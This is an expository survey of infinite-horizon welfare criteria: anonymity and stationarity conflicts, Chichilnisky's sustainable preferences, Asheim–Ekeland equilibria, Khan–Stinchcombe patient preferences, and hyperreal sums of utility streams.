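This agent can still choose which further reorderings to ignore. Let p bring rewards in periods 1, 6, 15, 28, ... and q in periods 3, 10, 21, 36, .... The gaps keep growing, so no fixed block length can match the rewards up. If the agent ignores reorderings within blocks that end at 3, 10, 21, 36, ..., the streams tie, because each block contains one reward from each stream. If the blocks end at 1, 6, 15, 28, ... instead, p is better, because only p has a reward in the first block and each later block contains one from each stream. The agent can add the reorderings within either family of blocks to the fixed-step group, but not those within both.

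A free ultrafilter, which consistently classifies every set of dates as either large or negligible, with all finite sets negligible, can settle all such choices at once. The agent ranks x at least as high as y if the running total of x is at least that of y on a large set of dates. This ranking is complete and satisfies strong Pareto, but it is non-constructive. Lauwers proved that if a group built from divisions of time into finite blocks cannot be enlarged without violating Pareto, it yields an ultrafilter on those divisions, so nobody can describe the group explicitly. The same holds if the group is large enough, together with Pareto, to rank every pair of streams of zeros and ones.

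### Delaying a stream by one period

Fixed-step anonymity conflicts with stationarity. The stream b is a delayed by one period, with a 0 in front. Suppose that the odd swap doesn't matter to the agent, so a and b tie. By stationarity, they still tie when we put a 0 in front of each:

(0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

The left stream is b, so by transitivity a ties with (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). But a is better in period 1 and equal everywhere else, which contradicts strong Pareto. The proof uses neither completeness nor continuity, so leaving other pairs unranked does not avoid the contradiction.

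A small change to the argument gives a result that *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) attributes to Bhaskar Dutta. If b were at least as good as a, then (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) would be at least as good as b, and therefore at least as good as a, which contradicts strong Pareto. So if an agent's preferences are stationary and satisfy strong Pareto, and the agent can compare a with b, it must prefer a.

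Preferring stream a to stream b is poor evidence that an agent gives later utility less weight, although Dutta's result is often read as a weak form of impatience. Stream b is a reordering of a, which suggests indifference, but it is also the result of adding a bad period to a, which suggests that b is worse. Over a finite horizon, adding a period makes the stream longer, so the new stream cannot be a reordering of the old one. Over an infinite horizon it can be, and stationarity supports ranking b below a.

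Demichelis and colleagues explain the conflict in terms of groups. If the agent ignores a reordering, stationarity requires it also to ignore the same reordering started one period later. Starting the odd swap one period later gives the even swap, and no agent whose preferences satisfy strong Pareto can ignore both.

A patient agent can ignore some reorderings that move infinitely many periods. Suppose that period 10 trades places with 11, 100 with 101, 1,000 with 1,001, and so on. If we delay and combine these swaps any finite number of times, entries far enough ahead still move only within short stretches near the powers of ten. Repeating any such reordering therefore eventually returns each entry to its original period, and a stationary ranking that satisfies strong Pareto can ignore all these reorderings. But Demichelis and colleagues show that when the group of reorderings such an agent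 ignores comes from dividing time into consecutive blocks, each reordering in it must leave infinitely many periods where they are. They also report Mitra's finding that neither overtaking nor catching-up ignores any group larger than the finite reorderings.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra found that stationarity conflicts even with finite anonymity if the agent has a real-valued score. Basu and Mitra had already ruled out a score with strong Pareto, so the new theorem assumes much less. Besides stationarity and finite anonymity, it requires that

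- raising entries never lowers the score,
- lowering the first period of a constant stream makes it worse, and
- within some range of utility levels, the score of a constant stream changes without jumps as the level rises.

The proof takes two levels in that range, l and h, with l below h. The score of (l, h, h, ...) is at least that of l forever and below that of h forever. Since the score of constant streams has no jumps in this range, there is a level m below h such that

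(m, m, m, ...) ties with (l, h, h, h, ...).

Putting m in front of both streams leaves the constant stream unchanged, so (m, m, m, ...) also ties with (m, l, h, h, ...). Swapping the first two periods of that stream gives (l, m, h, h, ...), which must tie with (l, h, h, h, ...). Stationarity lets us remove the common l, so (m, h, h, ...) ties with (h, h, h, ...). But m is below h, so (m, h, h, ...) must be worse, which contradicts the tie.

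Without stationarity, the other conditions are compatible, because ranking streams by their worst period satisfies them all. The assumption about jumps explains why Dubey and Laguzzi could find a stationary score for Y = {1, 2, 3, ...} that ignores every reordering, since no m lies between neighbouring levels. For utilities between 0 and 1, Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra conjecture that the impossibility holds even if the score may jump everywhere. The theorem does not apply to an agent without a score, such as one that ranks streams by catching-up.

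### Reordering both streams alike

The conflicts so far come from requiring a stream to tie with its own reorderings. A weaker requirement is that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are reordered in the same way. Goodman and Lederman call this permutation invariance. They defend it as a form of impartiality with the example of an agent that ranks x above y only when x is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. This agent favours no period, yet it violates strong anonymity because it prefers (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to its reordering a.

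Permutation invariance is compatible with strong Pareto, but complete preferences can't satisfy both. The proof, which Goodman and Lederman credit to Amanda Askell, uses only the odd and the even swap. The odd swap turns a into b and b into a, so if the agent preferred a to b, it would also have to prefer b to a. An agent with complete preferences must therefore regard them as equally good. Removing the first reward from a gives the stream (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which by strong Pareto is worse than a and so worse than b. But the even swap exchanges this stream with b, so the stream would also have to be better than b.

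Goodman and Lederman show how many pairs a patient agent can rank when streams take only finitely many values. Under their third axiom, quasi-independence, if x is at least as good as y, this remains true after both are mixed with the same stream in the same proportions. Among all rankings that satisfy strong Pareto, permutation invariance and quasi-independence, there is a largest one, which places x at least as high as y whenever any of the others does. It does so exactly when the differences x − y add up to at least 0, or to positive infinity, in any order. On these streams it coincides with the utilitarian relation, the most cautious of the criteria that compare totals. When the only values are 0 and 1, the result holds without quasi-independence.

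An agent who accepts these axioms therefore cannot fill the gaps in the utilitarian relation with another criterion. Even (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) must remain unranked, although the first stream gives 2 as often as the second gives 1. Suppose the first were at least as good. Permutation invariance lets us reorder both streams so that the 2s fall in every tenth period and the 1s fall in the other nine. The 2s can start in any of the first ten periods, and quasi-independence lets us average over these ten cases. The first stream becomes 0.2 in every period and the second 0.9, so 0.2 forever would be at least as good as 0.9 forever, which contradicts strong Pareto.

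The argument works because permutation invariance ignores how often the rewards come. A single agent has a reason to reject this invariance, since for someone who lives through the periods in order, getting a reward half of the time is more than getting one a tenth of the time.

Goodman and Lederman also point out limits to the theorem. With three utility levels and no quasi-independence, an agent can rank (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). With infinitely many levels, an agent can make more comparisons even while satisfying all three axioms. For example, it may prefer (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/3, ...), because the first stream is ahead by a full unit infinitely often, while the second stream's lead shrinks toward zero.

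### Keeping strong anonymity

An agent who insists on strong anonymity must give up some sensitivity to improvements. With only the levels 0 and 1, it is easy to see how much. Let j be the number of 0s in a stream and k the number of 1s, and give the stream the score

1/(1 + j) − 1/(1 + k),

where a fraction counts as zero if its denominator is infinite. This score rewards every improvement except those that start and end with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s. In those cases the improved stream is a reordering of the original, so strong anonymity forces a tie.

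With more levels, one option is the rank-discounted rule of Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim, which Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra discuss. It values a stream by the lowest discounted sum that rearranging its entries can reach or approach, so the worst-off periods get the most weight, whenever they occur. A period counts only if all but finitely many others are better by at least some fixed amount. Rearrangement can postpone the rewards in the streams a and b indefinitely, so these streams are worth no more than (0, 0, 0, ...).

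The rule also violates stationarity. With β = 1/2, and the weights scaled to add up to 1, it assigns 0.4 to a constant stream of 0.4 and 0.35 to (0.4, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...). Without the common first period, the values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the preference reverses. In Ramsey's saving model, however, later generations who use the same rule will want to continue the original best plan. That plan is the same as under ordinary discounting if capital is scarce, and keeps consumption constant if capital is plentiful.

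Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2024), in *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, keep the axiom for a different reason. If two policies lead to generations of different sizes, there is no natural way to match the people in one future with those in the other, so a comparison cannot rely on anyone's position in a sequence. They derive a criterion called strongly anonymous utilitarianism and show that in Ramsey's model it selects an efficient and sustainable stream.

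In *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, Lauwers (2011) questions whether strong anonymity suits generations that follow one another, and proposes an incomplete version of the rank-discounted rule that satisfies only finite anonymity. The doubt seems justified, and also applies to a single long-lived agent. A stream with a reward in every millionth period is a reordering of the stream with a reward in all the other periods. Strong anonymity therefore forbids an agent to prefer the frequent rewards. Finite anonymity allows that preference, but it also allows the agent to prefer the rare rewards.

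## Do Chichilnisky's sustainable preferences avoid favouring the present?

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, compared the present as a whole with the future as a whole, whereas anonymity axioms compare individual periods. She required only that neither the present nor the future alone should determine the ranking. She had in mind problems such as nuclear waste and climate change, where the costs come now and the benefits much later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, utility 200 years from now counts about 1/17,000 as much as the same utility today. Her preferences also give the far future a weight that does not shrink with delay. But between individual periods, they favour the earlier one as much as discounting does.

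### Two kinds of dictatorship

Chichilnisky assumed a real-valued function W that ranks all streams with utilities between 0 and 1 and satisfies strong Pareto. Write [x, z]ₖ for the stream that follows x up to period K and z afterwards. W is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever W(x) > W(y), there is a date N such that

W([x, z]ₖ) > W([y, z′]ₖ) for every K > N and all streams z and z′.

Under a dictatorship of the present, every strict preference has a date after which no change to the utilities in either stream can overturn it. The first axiom, no dictatorship of the present, requires at least one strict preference with no such date.

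W is a dictatorship of the future if, whenever W(x) > W(y), there is a date N such that

W([z, x]ₖ) > W([z′, y]ₖ) for every K > N and all streams z and z′.

Here the agent's strict preferences survive any change to the early periods. The second axiom, no dictatorship of the future, rules this out.

Every discounted sum violates the first axiom. Suppose β = 0.99 and x has 0.01 more discounted utility than y. The periods after K contribute at most 100 × 0.99ᴷ to each sum, so changing both continuations can shift the comparison by at most twice that amount. From K = 986 onwards, this shift is less than 0.01, so no change after period K can reverse the preference. A discount factor closer to 1 only makes the required K larger. The same argument works for any positive weights with a finite sum, such as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ….

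More generally, any W that is continuous in the product topology is a dictatorship of the present, because closeness in that topology restricts utilities in only finitely many periods. An agent who accepts the first axiom, which rules out such dictatorships, must therefore give up continuity in the product topology but can keep continuity in the sup norm.

Long-run averages violate the second axiom because they don't depend on the first K entries, for any K. But Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999) point out in *Intergenerational Choice* that any agent who satisfies strong Pareto already meets this axiom. If x is better than y in the first period and equal to it afterwards, the agent prefers x, but becomes indifferent if the early entries of both streams are replaced with the same numbers. So only the first axiom further restricts Chichilnisky's preferences.

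### Adding the two parts

A discounted sum plus a long-run average can satisfy both axioms, though neither does alone. Chichilnisky compares this combination to a finite history in which the weights decline but the last generation gets some extra weight.

Her main theorem shows that there is essentially no other way, provided that W is continuous in the sup norm and linear. Linearity means that the rate at which the agent trades utility in one period against utility in another never depends on the levels of utility. Under these conditions,

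W(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + ... + φ(x),

where every weight λₜ is positive, the weights have a finite sum, and φ is a linear function that responds only to the far future.

Chichilnisky derives this from a general decomposition theorem for measures, but there is a short direct proof. Let λₜ be the value of a single unit of utility in period t, which is positive by Strong Pareto. By linearity, λ₁ + ... + λₙ is the value of n periods of 1 followed by zeros. This is less than the value of 1 forever, so the weights have a finite sum. Let φ(x) be W(x) minus the weighted sum. It is zero for every stream with finitely many positive entries, and it is never negative, because x is at least as good as the same stream with zeros after any given date. If φ were zero for all streams, W would be a weighted sum and would violate the first axiom.

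The proof also shows why these preferences are not patient. Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero, so λₙ must eventually fall below λ₁. Moving a unit reward from period 1 to such a period n lowers W by λ₁ − λₙ, and φ can't offset this loss because it does not respond to changes in finitely many periods. The agent therefore violates finite anonymity. When two streams differ in only finitely many periods, the agent ranks them as the weighted sum does. With β = 0.5, a unit for the eleventh generation counts for 1/1024 of a unit for the first, and adding φ does not change that ratio.

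Sustainable preferences do give the far future as a whole some weight. Chichilnisky's example is an economy that depends on a forest. Suppose that saving the forest reduces utility by 0.1 in each of the first ten periods, while destroying it makes utility fall permanently from 1 to 0 after period 50. With β = 0.9, the reduction has a discounted value of 0.65 and the permanent loss only 0.05, so an agent who considers only the discounted sum will destroy the forest. If W gives half its weight to the discounted sum and half to the long-run limit, an agent who maximises W will save the forest, because the permanent loss lowers the limit by 1. This agent would still save it if the loss began only after period 5,000.

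This protection covers only permanent losses. If the forest grew back after a billion periods, destroying it would not change the limit. The agent would then destroy it, because a billion generations without a forest would count for 0.05 units in all.

### Measuring the far future

Economists describe φ as a purely finitely additive measure. A measure assigns a size to each set of dates, and the size of the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. A measure is countably additive if this also holds for every infinite list of disjoint sets. The weights λₜ define a countably additive measure, in which the size of a set is the sum of its dates' weights. A countably additive measure that gives every single date size zero must give every set size zero, because every set of dates is a countable union of single dates.

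A purely finitely additive measure gives each date size zero but the set of all dates a positive size. Density behaves like this where it exists, but φ must also assign a size to sets that have no density. If x is a stream of zeros and ones, φ(x) is the size of the set of dates with a 1. If x has finitely many levels, φ(x) is the average of those levels, weighted by the sizes of the sets of dates on which they occur. Streams with finitely many levels can approximate any other bounded stream.

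A Banach limit is a φ that gives (1, 1, 1, ...) the value 1 and gives a stream the same value when its first period is removed. If a stream converges, its Banach limit is the ordinary limit. Some streams that do not converge also have only one possible value. Removing the first period of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so the two have the same Banach limit, and since they add up to (1, 1, 1, ...), that limit must be 1/2. But for a stream with ever longer runs of 1s separated by ever longer runs of 0s, some Banach limits give the value 0, others 1, and others a value in between.

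Chichilnisky also lists the lim inf, the lowest level that a stream keeps returning to or approaching, among her examples of purely finitely additive measures. This is a mistake, because the lim inf is not additive. It is 0 for each of the two alternating streams but 1 for their sum.

The theorem does not require φ to be a Banach limit or to treat different parts of the future fairly. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky describe a criterion that adds a weighted sum to a Banach limit of the even-numbered entries alone. It satisfies both axioms but ignores what happens to odd-numbered generations in the long run. In their interpretation, the odd numbers stand for generations that will live if a huge meteorite hits the Earth, and the even numbers for those that will live if it does not.

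φ cannot give every infinite group of generations some weight in the far future. The dates can be matched one-to-one with the rational numbers between 0 and 1, and each real number in that interval is the limit of a sequence of different rationals. Choosing one such sequence for each real number gives uncountably many infinite groups of dates, any two of which share only finitely many dates. Since φ ignores finite sets, the sizes of any finite number of these groups add up as if the groups were disjoint. If the whole future has size 1, then for each whole number n, at most n groups can have size 1/n or more, so only countably many groups can have positive size. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky suggest protecting only groups that consist of the possible consequences of some event, since there are only countably many events.

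### Delay reverses the ranking

Sustainable preferences also violate stationarity. Take half weight on a discounted sum with β = 0.5 and half on the long-run limit, and let

x − y = (2.5, −1, −1, −1, ...).

(Dividing all utilities by 2.5 would bring them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking.) The discounted difference is 2.5 − (1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 1.5, and the difference in the limit is −1. The total is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25, so the agent prefers x. Adding the same first period to both streams halves the discounted difference to 0.75 but leaves the difference in the limit at −1. The total is then (0.75 − 1)/2 = −0.125, so the agent prefers y.

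No choice of weights makes a linear sustainable preference stationary. If a linear W were stationary, putting a 0 in front of every stream would multiply all values by the same constant c. Each λₜ would then be c times the one before, and c would be below 1 because the weights have a finite sum. The far-future part, φ, would also shrink by the factor c, so (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) would have c times the value of (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) under φ. But φ ignores the first period, so it gives both streams the same value. That value must then be zero, which leaves W with no far-future part. In 2006, Asheim and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether a nonlinear sustainable preference could be stationary.

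If the agent counts delays afresh from each new date, the reversal makes its plans inconsistent. In period 1 it prefers y to x for the periods from 2 onwards, but in period 2 it prefers x. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, trace this to the two parts of W. As a date comes closer, its weight in the discounted sum rises, while the weight of the infinite future stays the same. They also mention Jackson and Yariv's theorem that a group whose members discount at different rates becomes time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and no single member dictates. A sustainable preference is much like a compromise between an impatient member and a patient one.

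An agent can avoid the inconsistency by attaching its weights to calendar dates. But as time passes, the weights on the remaining dates shrink towards zero, and the agent comes to care almost only about the limit.

### The plan that never starts

Under these preferences, an agent may have no best plan. Suppose that present practice brings 0.8 in every period. In any one period the agent can switch to conservation, which brings 0 in that period and 0.9 in every later period. With β = 0.5 and equal weights as before, never switching is worth (1.6 + 0.8)/2 = 1.2. Switching in period n raises the limit to 0.9 but lowers the discounted sum by 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. A switch in period 4 is worth about 1.206 and one in period 10 about 1.249. Delaying the switch by one more period is always better, but never switching is worse than switching in period 4 or any later period. An agent who measures delays from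 the current period will therefore keep postponing the switch and never make it.

Asheim and Ekeland prove that this happens in Ramsey's model of saving, where output depends on a single stock. The agent can follow the best discounted plan for any length of time before moving to a path with a higher stock, and the later it moves, the less the discounted sum falls. Figuières and Tidball (2012), in *Sustainable Exploitation of a Natural Resource*, report the same difficulty for renewable resources. They avoid it by considering only mixtures of two policies, the best discounted one and one that leads to the highest utility the resource can sustain forever. A best mixture exists, but only because this restriction prevents the agent from freely combining early exploitation with late conservation.

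This problem does not arise for a resource that does not renew itself, but in that case φ has no effect on the best plan. Chichilnisky reports the economist Geoffrey Heal's result that the best plan is the same as under discounting, because no positive level of consumption can last forever. If people also value the remaining stock, the best plan leaves some of it unused.

Chichilnisky responds by dropping the constant discount factor. *Sustainable development* (2010) restates a theorem from her article *What is Sustainable Development* (1997): for a renewable resource, a best plan exists if and only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. This plan leads to the highest sustainable utility. With equal weights and a long finite horizon, utility under the best plan also stays near that level for more and more of the time as the horizon grows.

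Chichilnisky argues that people already discount the future at rates that fall as the delay grows. The studies she cites, whose evidence she calls tentative, suggest rates of 15 per cent or more for delays of up to about five years, 5 per cent for 30 to 50 years and about 2 per cent for a century. She compares this to hearing, where people notice a given increase in volume less when the sound is already loud.

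Changing the weights in the switching example to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shows how the reply works. These weights still have a finite sum, but the discount rate from one period to the next falls from 300 per cent at the start to about 2 per cent after a hundred periods. Late in the sequence, the periods after a switch have a large combined weight compared with the period of the switch, so further delay eventually lowers the weighted sum. The best date is now period 17, but the weighted sum alone selects it, and φ no longer affects the choice. The reply also does not remove the inconsistency, because if the agent counts delays afresh in each period, the best date is always sixteen periods away.

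Asheim and Ekeland keep a constant discount rate and look for an equilibrium instead of a best plan. Each generation has Chichilnisky's preferences and chooses its own consumption, knowing how later generations will respond to the stock it leaves them. If the initial stock is small enough for an extra unit to yield more than the discount rate, the outcome is the same as under discounting. If the stock is large, the generations may conserve more than under discounting. Each may expect its successors to keep the stock above some threshold, but to run it down if it ever falls below. Consuming slightly too much then causes a permanent loss, which lowers φ. Asheim and Ekeland find this pattern attractive because people have a reason to help later generations who would be worse off than themselves, but no unlimited duty to enrich those who will be better off.

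### Nobody can describe the far-future part

Lauwers proved that the existence of purely finitely additive measures cannot be shown without the axiom of choice (*Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, 2010). In *Intergenerational equity, efficiency and constructability* (2010), he concluded that the far-future part of Chichilnisky's criterion has no explicit description.

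To see why, suppose that every set of real numbers has the Baire property, which is consistent with dependent choice. Let φ give the set of all dates size 1. Adding or removing finitely many dates does not change a set's size, so by a topological zero-one law, all sets of dates outside some meagre collection have the same size. Call these sets typical. The complement of a typical set is usually typical too, so the common size must be 1/2. But one can divide the dates into three typical sets so that the union of the first two is also typical. That union then has size 1/2, although it should have size 1, because each of its two parts has size 1/2.

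The objection is weaker for convergent streams if φ is a multiple of a Banach limit, because φ is then a multiple of the stream's limit. Asheim and Ekeland apply the criterion only to streams whose discounted average has a limit as the discount rate goes to zero. But this restriction makes the ranking incomplete, and incompleteness was Chichilnisky's main complaint about the overtaking criterion.

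The agent can have an explicit and complete ranking if it gives up linearity. Adding the lim inf to a discounted sum gives a score that is continuous in the sup norm and satisfies strong Pareto and both of Chichilnisky's axioms. But this score is not separable. For example, the choice between early and late rewards in the odd periods may depend on what happens in the even ones. Lauwers' result therefore counts against the linear form of the criterion, not against the two axioms. Because the weights in the discounted sum still shrink, the explicit version is just as impatient between individual periods as the linear one.

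### Keeping stationarity instead

In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim and colleagues kept Koopmans' recursive form but dropped his condition that the ranking of outcomes in the first two periods must not depend on later ones. They replaced it with a principle they call Hammond Equity for the Future, which applies when the present is better off than a future with constant utility. Under this principle, a sacrifice now that raises utility in every later period cannot make the stream worse, as long as the present remains better off. Both utilitarians and egalitarians can accept this, because the sacrifice benefits infinitely many people who are worse off.

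In the simplest case, the value of a stream is W(x₁, x₂, ...) = V(x₁, w), where w is the value of the stream from period 2 onwards and

- V(x₁, w) = (1 − β)x₁ + βw if x₁ is below w,
- V(x₁, w) = w if x₁ is at least w.

This does not yet determine W, because each value depends on the next and there is no last period to start from. Asheim and colleagues therefore choose a date T, provisionally value everything from T onwards at its lim inf, and work backwards to period 1. As T increases, the result never rises, and its limit is W.

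Their ethical example compares streams that open with (1, 4) and (2, 2). If every later period brings 5, they think one may prefer (1, 4), since the second generation is still worse off than those who follow. If every later period brings 2, choosing (1, 4) would take from the worst-off generation to enrich the best-off. With β = 0.6, the formula ranks (1, 4) higher in the first case, by 3.16 to 3.08, and (2, 2) higher in the second, by 2 to 1.6.

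These rankings satisfy both of Chichilnisky's axioms, and they are stationary because V increases with w for any first-period utility. But they violate strong Pareto. A stream's value never exceeds its lim inf, so a stream that gives 1 for a million periods and 0 afterwards is valued no more than a stream of all zeros.

They are not patient either. They meet all the other conditions of Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra's theorem that a stationary score cannot satisfy finite anonymity, so they must violate finite anonymity. For example, with β = 0.6, (4, 1, 5, 5, ...) is worth 3.4 but (1, 4, 5, 5, ...) is worth only 3.16, so the agent prefers to have the better outcome first.

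### Giving no single period any weight

Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, develop preferences that they had introduced in 2018 and call patient and Pareto-responsive. In the most tractable version, the value of a stream is

S(x) = L(g(x₁), g(x₂), g(x₃), ...),

where L is a Banach limit and g is an increasing function that may give extra utility less value at higher levels. Chichilnisky's weighted sum is absent, and with it the impatience between individual periods. The agent is indifferent to every finite reordering, and also to many infinite ones, provided that the distance each entry moves becomes negligible compared with its date. Adding a common first period changes nothing, so the preferences are stationary.

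The agent is also indifferent to any improvement confined to finitely many periods, which makes S a dictatorship of the future in Chichilnisky's sense. Khan and Stinchcombe reply that this is no real failure of the Pareto principle. They treat an infinite stream as the limit of ever larger finite populations, in which a fixed number of generations becomes a vanishing share of the population. In their view, a patient agent must respond only to improvements that affect the long-run distribution of utility, such as a fixed increase in every tenth period.

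Khan and Stinchcombe's new paper adds a stronger equity condition, because a Banach limit can still be quite impatient. Suppose a history has 20,000 periods and each period's weight is 0.1 per cent smaller than the last. Neighbouring periods have almost the same weight, but the first half of the history has about 99.995 per cent of the total. If the weights fall ever more slowly while the history grows faster still, these weighted averages lead to a Banach limit that ignores delays of any fixed length but gives the later half no weight. Khan and Stinchcombe therefore require indifference to almost all reorderings of the large finite populations, including one that exchanges the two halves, so that only the share of generations at each level of utility matters.

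When present actions can do irreversible harm, the best policies under these preferences are sustainable, whereas an agent who discounts the future at any positive rate may accept the harm. These preferences still have a non-constructive element, because every Banach limit is purely finitely additive. Giving each generation a negligible share of the weight is reasonable as an approximation to a long but finite history. But if history really is infinite, an agent with these preferences has no reason to prevent a disaster that lasts a million periods and then ends.

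## Do infinite and infinitesimal numbers remove the need to discount?

If an agent adds up gains on a real-valued scale, enough copies of a small gain always match a large one. This is the Archimedean property: for any positive real number r and any real number s, some whole number N makes N × r at least as large as s. A patient agent who compares running totals violates this property because they prefer 0.001 in every period to a single reward of any size, so no finite number of single-period units adds up to the permanent gain.

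According to Hölder's theorem, values that one can add and rank fit into the real numbers exactly when they have the Archimedean property. To add up rewards patiently, an agent therefore needs a larger number system that includes infinite and infinitesimal numbers.

### Numbers built from sequences

The hyperreal numbers are such a system. Each hyperreal number is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers, and addition and multiplication work entry by entry. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a large set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its entries are greater at a large set of positions.

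As before, a free ultrafilter determines which sets are large. Either a set or its complement is large, but never both. Any set that contains a large set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and no finite set is large. Changing finitely many entries of a sequence therefore never changes the number it represents.

The sequence (1, 2, 3, ...) represents a number called ω. It is greater than every real number, because all but finitely many of the sequence's entries exceed any given real number. The sequence (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) represents its reciprocal, 1/ω, which is infinitesimal, meaning that it is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

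The hyperreal sum of a stream is the number that its running totals represent:

- 1 + 1 + 1 + ... has the running totals 1, 2, 3, ... and equals ω.
- 2 + 2 + 2 + ... has the running totals 2, 4, 6, ... and equals 2ω.
- 0 + 1 + 1 + ... has the running totals 0, 1, 2, ... and equals ω − 1.

Ordinary summation gives all three streams the same infinite total. Ord (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* that this failure to distinguish between streams has pushed economists into discounting for a purely technical reason. The hyperreal sum also assigns values to streams that grow exponentially. For example, (1, 2, 4, ...) is worth 2^ω − 1. A stream with rewards of 1 only at the square-numbered dates is worth √ω, rounded down, which is infinite but an infinitesimal fraction of ω.

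Economists had used ultrafilters in this way before. Fleurbaey and Michel built rankings from them in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003), and Pivato developed the hyperreal sum as a measure of welfare in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (2008).

### Checking the axioms

Ranking streams by their hyperreal sums is the same as comparing their running totals on a large set of dates, as in the complete ranking from the discussion of reorderings. For any two streams x and y, exactly one of three sets of dates is large: those where x's running total is higher than y's, those where it is lower and those where the two are equal. The agent can therefore compare every pair. The ranking is also transitive, because if x leads y on one large set and y leads z on another, x leads z on their overlap, which is also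 large. Ties work in the same way.

Raising a single entry raises the running total from that date on. This covers all but finitely many dates, which form a large set, so strong Pareto holds. Reordering finitely many periods leaves the running total unchanged from some date on, so finite anonymity holds too. Pivato adds that there is neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future in Chichilnisky's sense. Her theorem that the weights on later periods must shrink does not apply because it assumes a real-valued score.

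Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, also derived the undiscounted sum from preferences, much as Koopmans had derived the discounted sum. Suppose an agent can compare any two programmes that differ in only finitely many periods. If the agent's preferences satisfy separability and finite anonymity, there is a one-period utility u such that the agent ranks any two such programmes by the undiscounted sum of their differences in u.

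Finite anonymity means that only the number of times each outcome occurs matters, and separability means that common outcomes cancel. A comparison therefore depends only on a difference in counts, such as two more days of fish and one fewer of meat. One can add such differences because an infinite future always has room for more copies. This produces a system of values that one can add and rank. By Hölder's theorem, u is real-valued exactly when that system is Archimedean. Pivato extends the result to programmes that differ in infinitely many periods by adding a weak continuity condition that depends on the ultrafilter, and the hyperreal sum follows.

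### Odd dates and even dates

The pair that running totals could not rank, x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), shows what completeness costs here. The running totals are

x: 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, ...
y: 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, ...

If the odd dates form a large set, x is worth ω and y is worth ω − 1. If the even dates do, the values are swapped. The axioms for an ultrafilter require one of the two sets to be large but don't determine which.

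Putting the same first period in front of both streams moves every running total one date later, so x leads at the even dates and y at the odd ones from the third on. The agent's preference reverses, whichever of these two sets of dates is large, so stationarity fails.

Suppose the agent restarts its count of dates each period, and the choice between x and y lies several periods ahead. Its preference then reverses with every period that passes. If it instead defines the large sets by calendar date, it keeps to its plans, but it cares whether a reward arrives in an odd or an even year, although it wants to treat all dates alike.

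### Accepting only what every ultrafilter supports

Ord considers three responses. The most cautious is to leave a sum undefined, or to say only that it is infinite, if its exact value depends on the ultrafilter. The boldest is to choose one ultrafilter and accept everything that follows from it. Ord prefers a middle course, in which a claim is determinately true if it holds for every free ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds for none, and indeterminate otherwise.

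Even when a sum's value depends on the choice of ultrafilter, many claims about it hold under every ultrafilter. The running totals of S = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on, so S is (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd dates and −ω/2 if it contains the set of even dates. The sign of S is therefore indeterminate, but under every ultrafilter S is infinite and smaller in absolute value than ω, and adding 7 to one of its terms raises it by exactly 7.

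For comparing streams, this middle course is equivalent to the overtaking criterion. A set of dates is large under every free ultrafilter exactly when it contains all but finitely many dates, so x is determinately better than y exactly when x's running total is higher than y's from some date on. Ord concedes that someone who wants only a ranking could use overtaking instead. The hyperreal sum also measures how much better one stream is than another.

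Pivato proves a similar result for sums over arbitrary finite sets of periods, and suggests treating two streams as practically equivalent if different ultrafilters rank them differently. This may work as a rule of thumb, but the resulting ties are not transitive. Different ultrafilters rank x and y differently, and still do if the first entry of x falls by 0.1. An agent who treated both pairs as ties would be indifferent between y and each version of x, but would prefer the original x to the reduced one.

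Ord also mentions that averaging over the ultrafilters might remove some of the indeterminacy. Intuitively, half of them make the odd dates large and half make the even dates large, so the two values of S average to 1/4. This is also the limit of its discounted sums as the discount factor approaches 1. Ord leaves open how to define such an average in general, but the agreement with discounting suggests that averaging could give a better ranking.

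### A discount factor infinitesimally below one

The sequence of discount factors 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on, with nth term 1 − 1/n, represents the hyperreal number β = 1 − 1/ω, which is infinitesimally less than 1. For each bounded stream x, the ordinary discounted sums under these factors form another sequence, and V(x) is the hyperreal number that this sequence represents. The agent prefers x to y if V(x) − V(y) is greater than some positive real number, and is indifferent between them if the difference is zero or infinitesimal.

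This ranking fills the gaps in the limit criterion of Jonsson and Voorneveld. It never reverses one of that criterion's preferences, though it can turn one into a tie if the discounted difference keeps returning towards zero. One can check its properties directly:

- **Completeness.** Every hyperreal number is above some positive real, below some negative real, or at most infinitesimally far from zero. The agent therefore prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent.
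- **Transitivity.** The agent finds x at least as good as y when V(x) − V(y) is above every negative real number. If this also holds for y and z, adding the two differences shows that it holds for x and z.
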